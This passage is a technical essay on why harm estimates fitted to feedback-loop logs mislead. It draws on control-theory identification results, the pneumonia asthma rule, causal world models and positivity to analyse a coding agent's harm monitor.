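A house with a thermostat shows the same reversal. If nobody touches the dial, the boiler works hardest when the house is coldest, so the log pairs strong heating with low temperatures. Control engineers have a formula for how far this misleads an analyst. It starts from the earlier equations for the heated house,

y = Gu + v

u = r − Fy

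where u is the heating, y the temperature, v the disturbances, r the outside signal, G the house's response and F the thermostat's reaction.

Engineers often estimate G one frequency at a time. A linear system responds to a steady oscillation with an oscillation of the same frequency, changed only in size and timing, so at any one frequency G and F are complex numbers. The spectrum Φ_u is the average power of u at that frequency, and the cross-spectrum Φ_yu is the average of y times the complex conjugate of u. Spectral analysis estimates G as Φ_yu / Φ_u. This is the slope of a line fitted to temperature against heating, and it is correct in an open loop.

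In a closed loop, solving the two equations gives

u = S(r − Fv)

y = S(Gr + v)

with S = 1/(1 + FG). If the outside signal and the disturbances are independent, products of r with v average to zero, which leaves

Φ_u = |S|² (Φ_r + |F|² Φ_v)

Φ_yu = |S|² (G Φ_r − F* Φ_v)

where F* is the complex conjugate of F. The factor |S|² cancels, and with unlimited data the estimate tends to

(G Φ_r − F* Φ_v) / (Φ_r + |F|² Φ_v)

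The denominator has a plus sign because the disturbances enter the heating as −Fv, and −F times its conjugate is +|F|². Enqvist's Linköping University lecture slides, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, give the spectrum of u with this plus sign but print a minus in the denominator of the final formula, which must be a slip.

Take a frequency at which G = 2, F = 0.5 and Φ_v = 1:

| Power of the outside signal, Φ_r | Share of the heating's power that comes from feedback | Estimate of G (true value 2) |
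|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −2 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 1.9 |

If the denominator had a minus sign, the first row would equal exactly 2, which happens to be the right answer, and the second row would require dividing by zero.

The formula is easier to understand as a weighted average. If w is the share in the middle column, then

estimate = (1 − w) × G + w × (−1/F)

The estimate mixes the response of the house with the negative inverse of the controller. When r is zero, the second equation becomes u = −Fy, so every pair of readings satisfies y = −u/F exactly. With this thermostat, a line fitted to those readings has a slope of −2 however the house responds to heating. More readings cannot correct the estimate, because the formula does not depend on how many there are.

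Engineers have known this since at least 1976, when Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström showed in their survey *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* that spectral and correlation methods return the inverse of the feedback. They credited the point to earlier work by Hirotugu Akaike, by Karl Johan Åström and Pieter Eykhoff, and by George Box and John MacGregor. According to the survey, Akaike explained that spectral analysis needs an input independent of the noise, a condition that feedback violates. Box and MacGregor showed that correlation methods fail for closed loops, proposed a test for feedback, and applied their methods to polymer viscosity and paper-machine data.

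Parametric methods can have the same problem as spectral methods. Enqvist simulated a simple system under an automatic controller and recorded 10,000 samples. A standard parametric model gave a biased estimate because its noise model was too simple, even though its equation for the system had the correct form. Methods that correctly model both the noise and the order of cause and effect can avoid the bias.

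The formula is a theorem about linear systems with a stable closed loop, and it applies to the coding agent only by analogy. In both cases, the error shrinks as more of the variation in actions comes from outside the loop. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) describes a related problem, which is that random error makes estimates least accurate at the frequencies where the controller works well.

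### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a program in that project that learned simple rules from patient records. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Because doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, they usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have withheld the care that made asthmatics appear to be at low risk.

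The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on AUROC, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients. They assumed the networks had learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected that, but they had no way to find other patterns of the same kind. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could fix it there by changing one number.

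Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of model, which shows the effect of each risk factor as a graph, to data on 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. It was the most accurate of the five models they compared, with a score of 0.858, and it again rated asthma as protective. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and they suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive treatment. The graphs helped them find suspicious effects, but they needed medical knowledge to tell which ones were wrong.

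The explanation for the asthma rule is plausible, but it is based on the doctors' judgement, not an experiment. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the doctors say only that asthmatics were "probably" admitted at once. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Other causes are possible. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* reports that among women in Spanish hospitals with pneumonia and chronic obstructive lung disease, those who also had asthma were less likely to die. It gives selection effects and milder illness on admission as possible reasons.

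The pneumonia models had asthma as an input but not the treatment that followed, so they attributed the treatment's benefit to the asthma. The coding agent's monitor makes nearly the reverse error, attributing the hazard's harm to the action because it has only the action as an input. A danger looks protective, as asthma did, only if the extra care more than offsets it. In the running example it does not, because hazardous cases still end in harm 6.5% of the time, against 1% for benign ones. But if asking cut the risk in hazardous cases to 0.5%, and the agent always asked in them, a monitor with the hazard as an input would learn that hazardous cases are safer than benign ones.

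Adding the treatment to the pneumonia models might not have fixed them. Doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, partly because of signs that never reach the record, so intensive care itself could have appeared to raise the risk of death. A trial that assigned care at random would show whether it does, but Caruana and colleagues point out that such a trial would usually be unethical.

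### Planning without what the agent saw

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) describes the same error in AI agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. To save computation, designers often use a partial model, which predicts the reward from a series of actions without predicting everything the agent will observe along the way. The agent that generated the training data chose its actions based on those observations, so anything it used that the model lacks is a confounder.

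In their example, an agent goes into a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1 point, hugging the grizzly loses half a point, and running away earns nothing. An agent that hugs whatever it meets earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 points on average.

Suppose the training data come from an agent that hugs 90% of the teddies it meets and 10% of the grizzlies. Nine in ten of the recorded hugs then involve a teddy. A partial model that receives only the actions "go to the forest" and "hug" predicts an average reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. As the recorded agent gets better at telling the bears apart, this prediction approaches 1.

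The error matters once the agent has an alternative. Rezende and colleagues add the option of staying at home, which earns 0.6. Even an agent that always hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies earns only 0.5 in the forest, so it should stay at home. An agent that plans with the partial model expects 0.85 from the forest and goes there.

Their repair is to give the model a variable that lies between what the agent saw and what it did, such as the action the agent intended before a random step sometimes replaced it. If the agent intends to hug 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies, hugs that follow an intention to hug earn 0.85 on average. Hugs that follow an intention to run earn 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35. Each intention occurs half the time, so the model correctly predicts 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25 for hugging whichever bear appears. The repair needs data in which the agent sometimes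 hugs when it intended to run.

Rezende and colleagues then calculated what each type of model would predict after training on each of 500 random policies in the forest. The uncorrected model became more overoptimistic as the recorded policy improved, as in the running example. In a simplified version of the game Pac-Man, planning with the uncorrected model scored visibly lower than planning with the corrected one, even though both had learned from the same policy's play. In a three-dimensional maze with food placed at random on the left or right, the corrected model correctly predicted food at the end of about half of its imagined walks, while the uncorrected model was too optimistic. These experiments tested AI systems in games, not deployed agents. Rezende and colleagues also mention a medical version, in which a model could learn that leaving hospital makes people healthier.

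### Models that treat their own choices as evidence

A related failure occurs when a model trained on someone else's decisions starts making its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records do not include what the expert was told. Every box opened in these records held a prize, so the model predicts a prize with certainty whichever box the expert opens, and it is always right.

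If the model now picks a box at random, it still predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence about where the prize was, but the model's own choice is not, because the model did not know. In symbols, with θ for the location of the prize and a for the choice, the model uses

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ)

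when it should drop the last factor and leave its estimate of the location at P(θ).

The same happens in the running example. When the agent chooses to proceed, the probability that the case is hazardous falls from 20% to 2.7%, because the agent usually asks instead when a case is hazardous. If an operator orders the agent to proceed, the probability stays at 20%. A monitor fitted to the log estimates a 1.5% risk of harm either way, so it is most misleading when people use it to overrule the agent.

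Self-delusion can also persist after bad results. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time, and the others paid out 25% of the time. An expert picked the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model then imitated the expert for 20 rounds without knowing which machine was best. In two of three runs, the model settled on a bad machine. In one of these, it chose the same machine 19 times and won only five times.

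The model did not switch because it treated its own choices as evidence of which machine was best. The expert is six times as likely to pick a machine if it is the best, so each time the model picks a machine, it multiplies the odds in that machine's favour by 6. A loss multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.75, or one third. Together these double the odds, so playing a machine and losing makes the model more confident in it. When Ortega and colleagues made the model learn only from the payouts, and not from its own choices, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the calculation does not depend on them.

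Language models can make this mistake with text because they continue a document that includes their own earlier words. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output is added to the data for its next round of training, the training will confirm its delusions. They add that if the recorded observations reveal most of what the expert knew, it makes little difference whether the model treats its own actions as evidence.

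*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the effect in a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The task was to open a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied between games. The training data came from experts who knew the whole code, so whenever an expert changed one of those five switches, the new setting was right. From this data, the model learned to predict success after its own guesses too.

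Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between the model's predicted chance of success and the true one. The gap was 1.39 after training on expert data and fell to 0.18 after further training on the model's own attempts, with failures labelled as such. The model's rate of opening the lock barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training mainly corrected its predictions. They note that a larger model or more of the same expert data would not have had this effect. For a harm predictor, the equivalent of those failed attempts would be cases in which an agent acted without the usual warning signs, some of which would end in real harm.

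They also describe how a good action can look bad even when nothing is hidden. In a card game, playing three diamonds in a row guarantees a win, while starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most don't play two more diamonds. A model trained on their games therefore favours starting with a heart. Similarly, a protective first step can look useless if the recorded agent seldom completed the procedure.

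### Models trained on the runs of today's agents

Researchers now train similar models on the runs of language-model agents, so that an agent can predict the results of its actions before it takes them. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, give the example of a shopping agent that has often seen a shipment follow a payment update. The agent may predict that sequence well and still be wrong about what will happen if the agent itself changes the payment.

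They prove a lower limit on this error for linear systems with normally distributed noise. Let γ be the strength with which a hidden cause affects the outcome, and let d be how far the average of that cause differs between cases where the recorded agent chose the action and cases where someone imposes it. Even the best possible predictor fitted to the recorded data has an average squared error of at least γ²d² when it forecasts the outcomes of imposed actions. In the running example, d corresponds to the fall in the share of hazardous cases from 69% to 20%.

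In simulations, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the squared error of a model fitted to recorded sequences from 0.043 to 16.3. The error of a model that knew the true causal structure stayed at 0.040. When Song and Cai made the recorded data a better guide to the hidden cause in a separate test, the gap between the two models fell from 0.254 to 0.132. So partial information about what the agent saw reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

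The results with real agents are harder to interpret. In simulated household tasks, agents succeeded 37% of the time with a model of recorded sequences and 50% with the proposed method, which looks for causal links between parts of the system. But agents with no such model succeeded in 42% of tasks, and agents with the correct causal structure in 43%, so knowing the true causes cannot by itself explain the gain. The method also treats each of the agent's actions as an experiment. If a hidden factor led the agent to choose an action, seeing the same pattern repeatedly does not make that action an experiment.

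*AnyGoal* (2026) describes a different way such models can fail. If the recorded policy almost always takes the same action in a given situation, the model can fit the data while ignoring its action input, and it then predicts what usually happened in that situation. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) therefore calls for both enough variation in the recorded actions and an argument that no hidden influence explains the result before anyone reads a fitted model as a prediction of what an action would do.

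That argument is simple when the log contains everything the agent used. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making* (2026) points out that this is true of many simulators and tabletop robot experiments, where the recorded and imposed harm rates agree once the analyst compares cases in which the agent had the same information. Where the log is incomplete, the paper recommends testing predictions by resetting the system and carrying out the alternative actions. Logs can be more complete for agents built on language models than for doctors, since most of what these agents react to is text that a developer could store. But the user who approves or refuses a command may know things about the project that aren't in that text.

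## When do the logs contain the answer at all?

An estimate from a log can be wrong even when the log contains the right answer, because the method fails to extract it. Statisticians call this bias, and a better method can remove it. A log can also fit several different answers equally well. The quantity is then not identifiable, which means that no method could determine it, even with unlimited data of the same kind.

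The two problems are easy to confuse because more data fixes neither. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that, for a linear system, a wrong noise model causes bias that persists even with infinite data. The right noise model would remove that bias.

Both problems can occur in the running example. If the log records which cases were hazardous, an analyst can correct the misleading harm rates of 3.8% for asking and 1.5% for proceeding by separating the hazardous cases from the rest. If it doesn't, the analyst knows only that 98 harms followed the 2,600 questions. If the agent had also asked in the other 7,400 cases, harm might have followed in none or all of them. The harm rate could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 75% for always asking and, by the same reasoning, from 1% to 27% for always proceeding. The true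 rates, 1.8% for asking and 4.8% for proceeding, fall inside these ranges, but the analyst can't tell from the log which action is safer.

Recording everything the agent saw would remove that ambiguity. But even a complete log can lack the answer if the agent's actions depended too closely on its observations.

### A log that fits every answer

Gustavsson and colleagues showed this in 1976 with a very small system, which can stand for a heated house. Let y(t) be the gap between the room's temperature and the target at hour t, u(t) the heating above or below its normal level, and e(t) a random disturbance that is new each hour. Then

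y(t) + a y(t−1) = b u(t−1) + e(t)

u(t) = g y(t)

The number a describes how the house behaves by itself, b is the effect of the heating, and g is the thermostat's reaction. The analyst wants to know a and b. Suppose that a = −0.9, b = 1 and g = −0.5. If the thermostat didn't react, 90% of a temperature gap would remain after an hour. When it does react, a room that is one degree too cold gets half a unit of extra heating, which warms it by another half a degree, so 40% of the gap remains.

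Putting the second equation into the first gives

y(t) = (bg − a) y(t−1) + e(t)

The log therefore determines only the combination bg − a, which is 0.4. If the analyst adds any number c to b and adds cg to a, the combination stays the same:

(b + c)g − (a + cg) = bg − a

So every pair (a + cg, b + c) fits the log equally well.

| c | a | b | What this model implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | 1 | The truth |
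| −1 | −0.4 | 0 | Heating does nothing, and the house returns to its target quickly by itself |
| 1 | −1.4 | 2 | Heating is twice as strong, and without it the temperature would run away |
| −2 | 0.1 | −1 | Heating cools the house |

All four models make the same forecasts with the same errors, so testing them on new data from the same thermostat cannot tell them apart. They differ only in what they predict would happen if somebody changed the thermostat.

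Knowing g doesn't help, because the analyst can already calculate it from the log by dividing heating by temperature, and it only shows which pairs fit. Knowing a would help, and an earlier test of how fast the house cools could provide it. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (2025) similarly finds that an observer who sees only a controlled system's outputs can infer how the whole loop behaves, but not the separate properties of the system and its controller.

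### Switching between regulators

Suppose the thermostat runs for part of the time with a weaker setting, g = −0.2. With this setting, 70% of a gap remains after an hour, because −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7. The analyst now has two equations:

−0.5b − a = 0.4

−0.2b − a = 0.7

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.3b = 0.3, so b = 1 and a = −0.9. The model in which heating has no effect doesn't fit, because it predicts that 40% of the gap remains under both settings.

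*System Identification, Lecture 8* (Pelckmans, 2010) derives the same result and shows that the solution is unique if and only if the two settings differ. It also gives a formula for how much worse a wrong model predicts. If each setting runs for half the time, the model with a = −0.4 and b = 0 has a mean squared error 8.8% higher than the true model's. If the weaker setting runs for only 1% of the time, the difference shrinks to 0.18%. With unlimited data, any share above zero is enough, but a small share requires a long log.

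Gustavsson and colleagues prove a general theorem about prediction-error methods, which choose the model whose forecasts of the next reading have the smallest errors. For linear systems whose properties stay constant, these methods succeed on closed-loop data, without any correction for the feedback, if there is enough outside input or enough switching between different regulators. The theorem also requires a delay in the loop, so that the heating cannot affect the reading it responds to, and a family of models that includes the true system and its noise.

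Outside input is enough, whatever the feedback does, if there are as many independent outside signals as there are controls and each varies sufficiently. Nobody has to record these signals separately, provided the log records the control itself. Without them, the number of different regulators must be at least

1 + (number of controls) / (number of measured outputs)

For one heater and one thermometer this means two settings, and for three heaters and one thermometer it means at least four.

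Weerts, Van den Hof and Dankers (2016), in *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks*, separate two questions that the 1976 definition combines. They use "identifiability" only for whether models could be told apart at all, given where outside signals and noise enter the system, and "data informativity" for whether the signals varied enough in a particular experiment. They show that in a single loop with an outside signal at the controller and separate noise at the output, an analyst can determine both the system and its controller.

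### Why a good fit cannot settle the question

One unchanging thermostat is sometimes enough, if its rule is complicated. Suppose it also reacts to the reading from an hour earlier:

u(t) = −0.5 y(t) − 0.2 y(t−1)

The log then follows

y(t) = 0.4 y(t−1) − 0.2 y(t−2) + e(t)

In the model of the house, the older reading y(t−2) can affect the temperature only through the heating. Its coefficient, −0.2, must therefore equal −0.2b, so b = 1. A longer delay between heating and temperature can help in the same way. Gustavsson and colleagues give the exact condition for a single linear regulator without noise or outside input, which requires the regulator to be complex enough, or the delay long enough, compared with the system.

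This conclusion depends on the assumption that the temperature responds directly only to the previous hour. If an analyst lets it depend on the previous two hours, the last equation can serve as a complete description of the house that fits the logs perfectly and gives heating no effect.

The same thing can happen with any linear, unchanging and noise-free regulator. Its rule holds at every moment in the log, so the analyst can add any multiple of that rule to the system's equation without affecting the fit. Write A, B, C, F and G for combinations of present and past values. If the system follows Ay = Bu + Ce and the regulator follows Fu = Gy, then

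(A + LG) y = (B + LF) u + Ce

also holds for every choice of L. Gustavsson and colleagues, who credit the point to earlier work by Bohlin, conclude that the data cannot in general show afterwards whether the system was identifiable. The analyst has to know something in advance about how complicated the system is. For a monitor, this means that an auditor should find out how the agent chose its actions before giving weight to the monitor's accuracy.

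The ambiguity disappears if the regulator is noisy, because its rule no longer holds exactly. It also disappears if the regulator is nonlinear, like a boiler that is either fully on or off, but only if the house is linear and the analyst assumes so. If the house might respond to its own temperature in equally complicated ways, a model in which heating has no effect can reproduce the whole log. With a noisy regulator, the analyst does not need to assume linearity.

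### Actions the agent never takes

The linear theorems don't cover a coding agent's choice between asking and proceeding, but the corresponding condition is simple. Suppose the log records whether each case was hazardous, and the agent always asks when a case is hazardous.

| | Agent asked | Agent proceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 2,000 cases, 100 harms | No cases |
| Benign | 800 cases, 8 harms | 7,200 cases, 72 harms |

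This log is consistent with any harm rate for proceeding in a hazardous case. If the agent always proceeded, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%, compared with 1.8% if it always asked. If proceeding in a hazardous case does harm less than 5% of the time, the agent's questions are making matters worse, and the log doesn't rule this out. Knowing that the agent asks 100% of the time doesn't help, just as knowing g didn't help with the thermostat.

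In causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with the effects of actions, the missing requirement is called positivity or overlap. Every action under study must have a probability above zero in every situation that occurs. The log must also contain everything that influenced both the action and the outcome.

Control theorists met the same limit in systems that learn from their own experience. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, recount a result that Borkar and Varaiya proved in 1979 for finite sets of situations and actions. A controller repeatedly fits a model to its own record and then acts in whatever way looks best under that model. In the long run the model satisfies

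P̂(s′ | s, π(s)) = P(s′ | s, π(s))

where P̂ is the fitted probability and π(s) is the action the controller has settled on in situation s. The model becomes correct for the actions it takes and may stay wrong about all others. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, point out that many current AI systems work in a similar way, by fitting a model of their environment and then improving their policy inside it.

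A controller of this kind can end up underestimating the best result it could achieve, but not overestimating it, because if it overrated an untried policy, it would try that policy and correct the estimate. A harm predictor fitted to another agent's log doesn't get this correction, so it can overestimate or underestimate the danger of actions the agent never took.

#### Rare actions and impossible ones

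Statisticians distinguish actions that are impossible in some situation from those that are merely rare. The original agent proceeds in 10% of hazardous cases, which gives 200 examples with 40 harms and a 95% confidence interval for the harm rate of about 14% to 26%. If it proceeded in only 1%, there would be 20 examples with four harms, and the interval would be 8% to 42%. A longer log would narrow either interval, but if the agent never proceeded, it would still contain no examples from which to estimate the harm rate.

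An empty cell doesn't show whether an action was impossible or just rare. An agent that proceeded in up to 0.15% of hazardous cases could leave no example among 2,000. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) argues that many supposedly impossible treatments in medical data are just very unlikely. The same is probably true of commands from a language model that samples its words at random, since it gives most commands some tiny probability. But if a rule in the surrounding software forces the agent to ask before every deletion, the probability that it deletes without asking is exactly zero.

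When an action is impossible, the estimate of its outcome should be a range. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) computes such a range by assuming a limit on how fast the outcome can change as the treatment changes, and applies the method to pesticide exposure and high blood pressure in pregnancy. That assumption doesn't apply to a choice between asking and proceeding, which have no scale between them. But an operator who assumes that proceeding is never safer than asking could narrow the range for hazardous cases from 0–100% to 5–100%.

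#### Better records can leave less overlap

Recording more of what the agent saw reduces hidden influences, but it also makes each recorded situation more specific. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) measured this in *Causal Inference out of Control*, using US avocado prices and sales from 2015 to 2018. They classed prices and sales as high or low, then looked for periods with the same recent sales but different prices.

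| Past sales readings taken into account | Share of data with no comparable high-price case | Share of data with no comparable low-price case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 0% |
| 7 | 15.1% | 9.0% |
| 9 | 25.9% | 19.7% |

An agent's transcript contains far more than nine readings, and hardly any transcript occurs twice. If a monitor treats each transcript as a unique situation, its training logs will never contain two different actions in the same situation.

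Some of this lack of overlap is only apparent. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) simulated a treatment that depended on one hidden variable but could be given or withheld at any value of it. When the analyst saw only many indirect signs of that variable, as in a long text, the treated and untreated groups seemed much more separate than they were. Irrelevant words can therefore make an action look certain when it was not. An analyst who knew which parts of a transcript mattered could discard the rest and recover the overlap, but discarding a part that mattered would bring back the hidden influence.

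### Why the monitor still gives a number

A fitted model returns a probability for any input, including combinations that never occurred. In the log with the empty cell, the answer depends on how the model fills gaps.

| How the model fills the gap | Predicted harm if the agent proceeds in a hazardous case |
|---|---|
| Returns the average harm rate of the whole log | 1.8% |
| Adds separate effects for the hazard and the action | 5% |
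| Adds one to every count, as ProbGuard does | 50% |
| True rate | 20% |

All three models can match the recorded cases closely. Neural networks may behave like the model in the first row. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant, close to the single prediction that would best fit the training data if the inputs were ignored. If an operator used the first-row model to pick the action with the lower predicted harm, the agent would proceed in every hazardous case, because the predicted harm for proceeding is 1.8% and the recorded harm for asking is 5%.

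The second row comes from a logistic regression with one term for the hazard and one for the action. In benign cases asking and proceeding are equally safe, so the model estimates that the action makes no difference and applies this to hazardous cases. Its 95% confidence interval there is 2.4% to 10%, which excludes the true 20%. With a million cases the interval would narrow to between 4.7% and 5.4%. The interval accounts for sampling error, but its calculation assumes that the action has the same effect in both kinds of case.

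Choosing the action with the best forecast makes this worse, because it favours actions whose forecasts are too high. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, tested this with a month of records from an online advertising company, covering about 880,000 advertisements. One policy showed whichever advertisement had the highest predicted chance of a click. Its estimated click rate was zero, compared with 1.1% for a random choice among advertisements that had already appeared on the page. Strehl and colleagues checked the policy's choices and found implausible advertisements rather than good ones the company had overlooked. A policy that considered only advertisements already shown on the page, and was trained with more weight on rarely shown ones, reached 1.3%.

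### Decisions that follow a fixed rule

A bank that predicts a default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask whether past records can be used to estimate how such predictions affect outcomes. The records contain a person's features x, the prediction ŷ and the outcome y. Deployed models usually calculate ŷ from x by a fixed rule, so each x appears with only one ŷ. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of the prediction is then not identifiable in general, because a model that ignores the recorded ŷ can recalculate it from x and fit the records just as well. The logs of the coding agent that always asks in hazardous cases have the same problem, with the agent's action in place of the bank's prediction.

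They also prove that the effect is identifiable in three cases. In the simplest, the predictions vary randomly, which identifies the effect of any prediction that the deployed model could have made for a person with given features.

The effect is also identifiable if the prediction rule is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the outcome is αx + βŷ, and the bank's rule is ŷ = γx² + ξx. The direct effect of x is a straight line, so any curvature in the outcomes must have come through the prediction. If γ is zero, the curvature disappears and we cannot separate the two effects.

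In the third case, the predictions fall into classes, such as "approve" and "reject". People just above and just below the cut-off between two classes are nearly identical, so a sudden jump in outcomes there must come from the prediction.

The results for complicated rules and for classes assume that the effects of the features and the prediction add up without interacting, at least if the analyst wants the effect for everyone. They do interact in the running example, where asking cuts the risk by 15 percentage points in hazardous cases and not at all in benign ones. This is why the model that added separate effects predicted 5% instead of 20%. A sharp cut-off in the agent's behaviour would reveal the effect of asking for borderline cases only, and the most dangerous cases are unlikely to be borderline.

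Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the theory on US census data with simulated effects of predictions. They fitted models to records produced by one predictor and tested them on records from a very different one. When the first predictor followed a simple linear rule, including its prediction as an input made the forecasts worse. The fitted model's estimate of the prediction's effect also included the features' direct effects, so the forecasts failed badly once the predictor changed. When the first predictor had random noise, a more complicated rule or rounded predictions, including the prediction removed almost all the error, and a small amount of noise was enough. Adding the agent's action to a monitor's input could likewise make its forecasts worse if the log contains no independent variation in the actions.

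An agent's memory can also provide variation. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner study a platform whose recommendations follow a fixed rule that depends on both the user's current behaviour and the platform's previous recommendation, so the same behaviour can lead to different recommendations. They prove that the effect of recommendations is identifiable if outside events shift users' behaviour at two successive steps and the platform responds sufficiently to those shifts. One shift is not enough in general when the analyst sees only the latest step. Their theorem assumes additive effects and covers numerical actions, so it applies to a coding agent only by analogy. For example, a coding agent might ask less often if it has just asked about something else. This variation would help only if the earlier question had no other effect on the outcome, such as making the user approve the next request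 without reading it.

### Can a new model version act as a second regulator?

Developers regularly replace the model behind an agent, which changes the agent's policy without anyone setting up an experiment. If the old version always asked in hazardous cases and the new one sometimes proceeds, the combined log will include hazardous cases where the agent proceeded, which the old log lacked.

Strehl and colleagues give this idea a statistical basis. Always showing advertisement A on one day and B on the next is equivalent, on average, to choosing between them at random, provided both days have equal numbers of visits from the same population. Their theorem covers any sequence of fixed policies that don't depend on the data used for the evaluation. They say no method works in general if a policy adapts to past results as well as to the current situation.

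The two versions must also differ in the situations that matter. For the linear house, any difference between two thermostat settings is enough, because heating has the same effect at every temperature. But the harm from a command can depend on the situation in any way. If both versions always ask in hazardous cases, the logs contain no examples of proceeding in one, however often either version asks in benign cases.

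The theorem on switching regulators assumes that the system stays the same while the regulator changes. Suppose the owner of the house weakens the thermostat from −0.5 to −0.2 and, on the same day, removes insulation from the walls, which changes a from −0.9 to −0.6. Both before and after these changes, 40% of a gap remains after an hour. An analyst who assumes the house stayed the same solves the two equations and gets a unique solution that fits the data perfectly, but it has b = 0, so the analyst wrongly concludes that heating does nothing.

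Changes in users or tasks have the same effect on an agent's log. With the tasks unchanged, the software update in the running example raises the number of harms in 10,000 cases from 210 to 330. If users also stopped giving the agent some of their riskier work, and the share of hazardous cases fell from 20% to 10%, there would be 215 harms. An update that nearly doubles the risk in hazardous cases would then appear to have changed almost nothing. If the log records the hazard, comparing hazardous cases before and after the update corrects this. It would not correct for a change that isn't in the log, such as users starting to keep backups.

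The timing of an update can depend on the harms. A developer may release a more cautious version in response to a run of accidents, and accidents may then become rarer partly because the bad luck has ended. An analyst would credit the new version with the whole improvement.

When users choose their own version, those who switch early may have different projects and habits from those who wait, which can bias estimates of a version's effect. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) measured this problem in four large comparisons on Twitter. In each, they estimated a feature's effect from users who had chosen it for themselves, then compared that estimate with the result of a randomised experiment on the same population. The estimate and the experimental result had opposite signs in three of the four.

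## Is it better to fit the logs directly or to use knowledge of the agent's policy?

An analyst can correct for feedback by modelling the influences the agent reacted to, or by using knowledge of how the agent chooses its actions. Control engineers have methods of both kinds, with theorems that cover linear systems. Each approach has a counterpart in statistics that also works when the agent is choosing between asking and proceeding.

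### Fitting the log as if there were no feedback

Direct identification fits a model to the recorded heating and temperature as if the data came from an open loop, without using the thermostat or the dial. The method is consistent if its estimate approaches the true value as the log grows. For a stable linear loop, Enqvist gives the same conditions for consistency as the theorem by Gustavsson and colleagues. The conditions are informative data, a delay in the loop, and a family of models that includes the true system and its noise.

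The noise condition matters because disturbances linger. A cold front that arrives at noon is still cooling the house at three o'clock. Engineers write the disturbance as v = H₀e, where e is a series of new, unpredictable shocks and H₀ describes how each one fades. The thermostat reacts to the lingering part, which has already affected earlier readings, but the delay keeps it from reacting to a new shock. If the fitted noise model H is correct, it predicts the lingering part from earlier readings and leaves only the new shock in the error. The heating doesn't depend on that shock, so the shock causes no bias. If H is wrong, part of the lingering disturbance stays in the error, and the fit attributes it to the heating.

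With unlimited data the estimate becomes G + B instead of G, and the size of the bias B at each frequency is

|B|² = (λ₀ / Φ_u) × (Φ_uᵉ / Φ_u) × |H₀ − H|²

Here λ₀ is the variance of the fresh shocks, Φ_u is the power of the heating, and Φ_uᵉ is the part of that power that comes from disturbances through the thermostat. The bias is zero if any of the three factors is zero. The first factor is small if the heating varies a lot compared with the shocks. The second is the share of the heating power that comes from feedback, which is zero in an open loop. The third is the error in the noise model.

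For the house with G = 2 and F = 0.5, and with λ₀ and |H₀| both equal to 1, the formula gives:

| Share of the heating's power that comes from feedback | Bias if the noise model is off by 1 | Bias if it is off by 0.5 | Bias if it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
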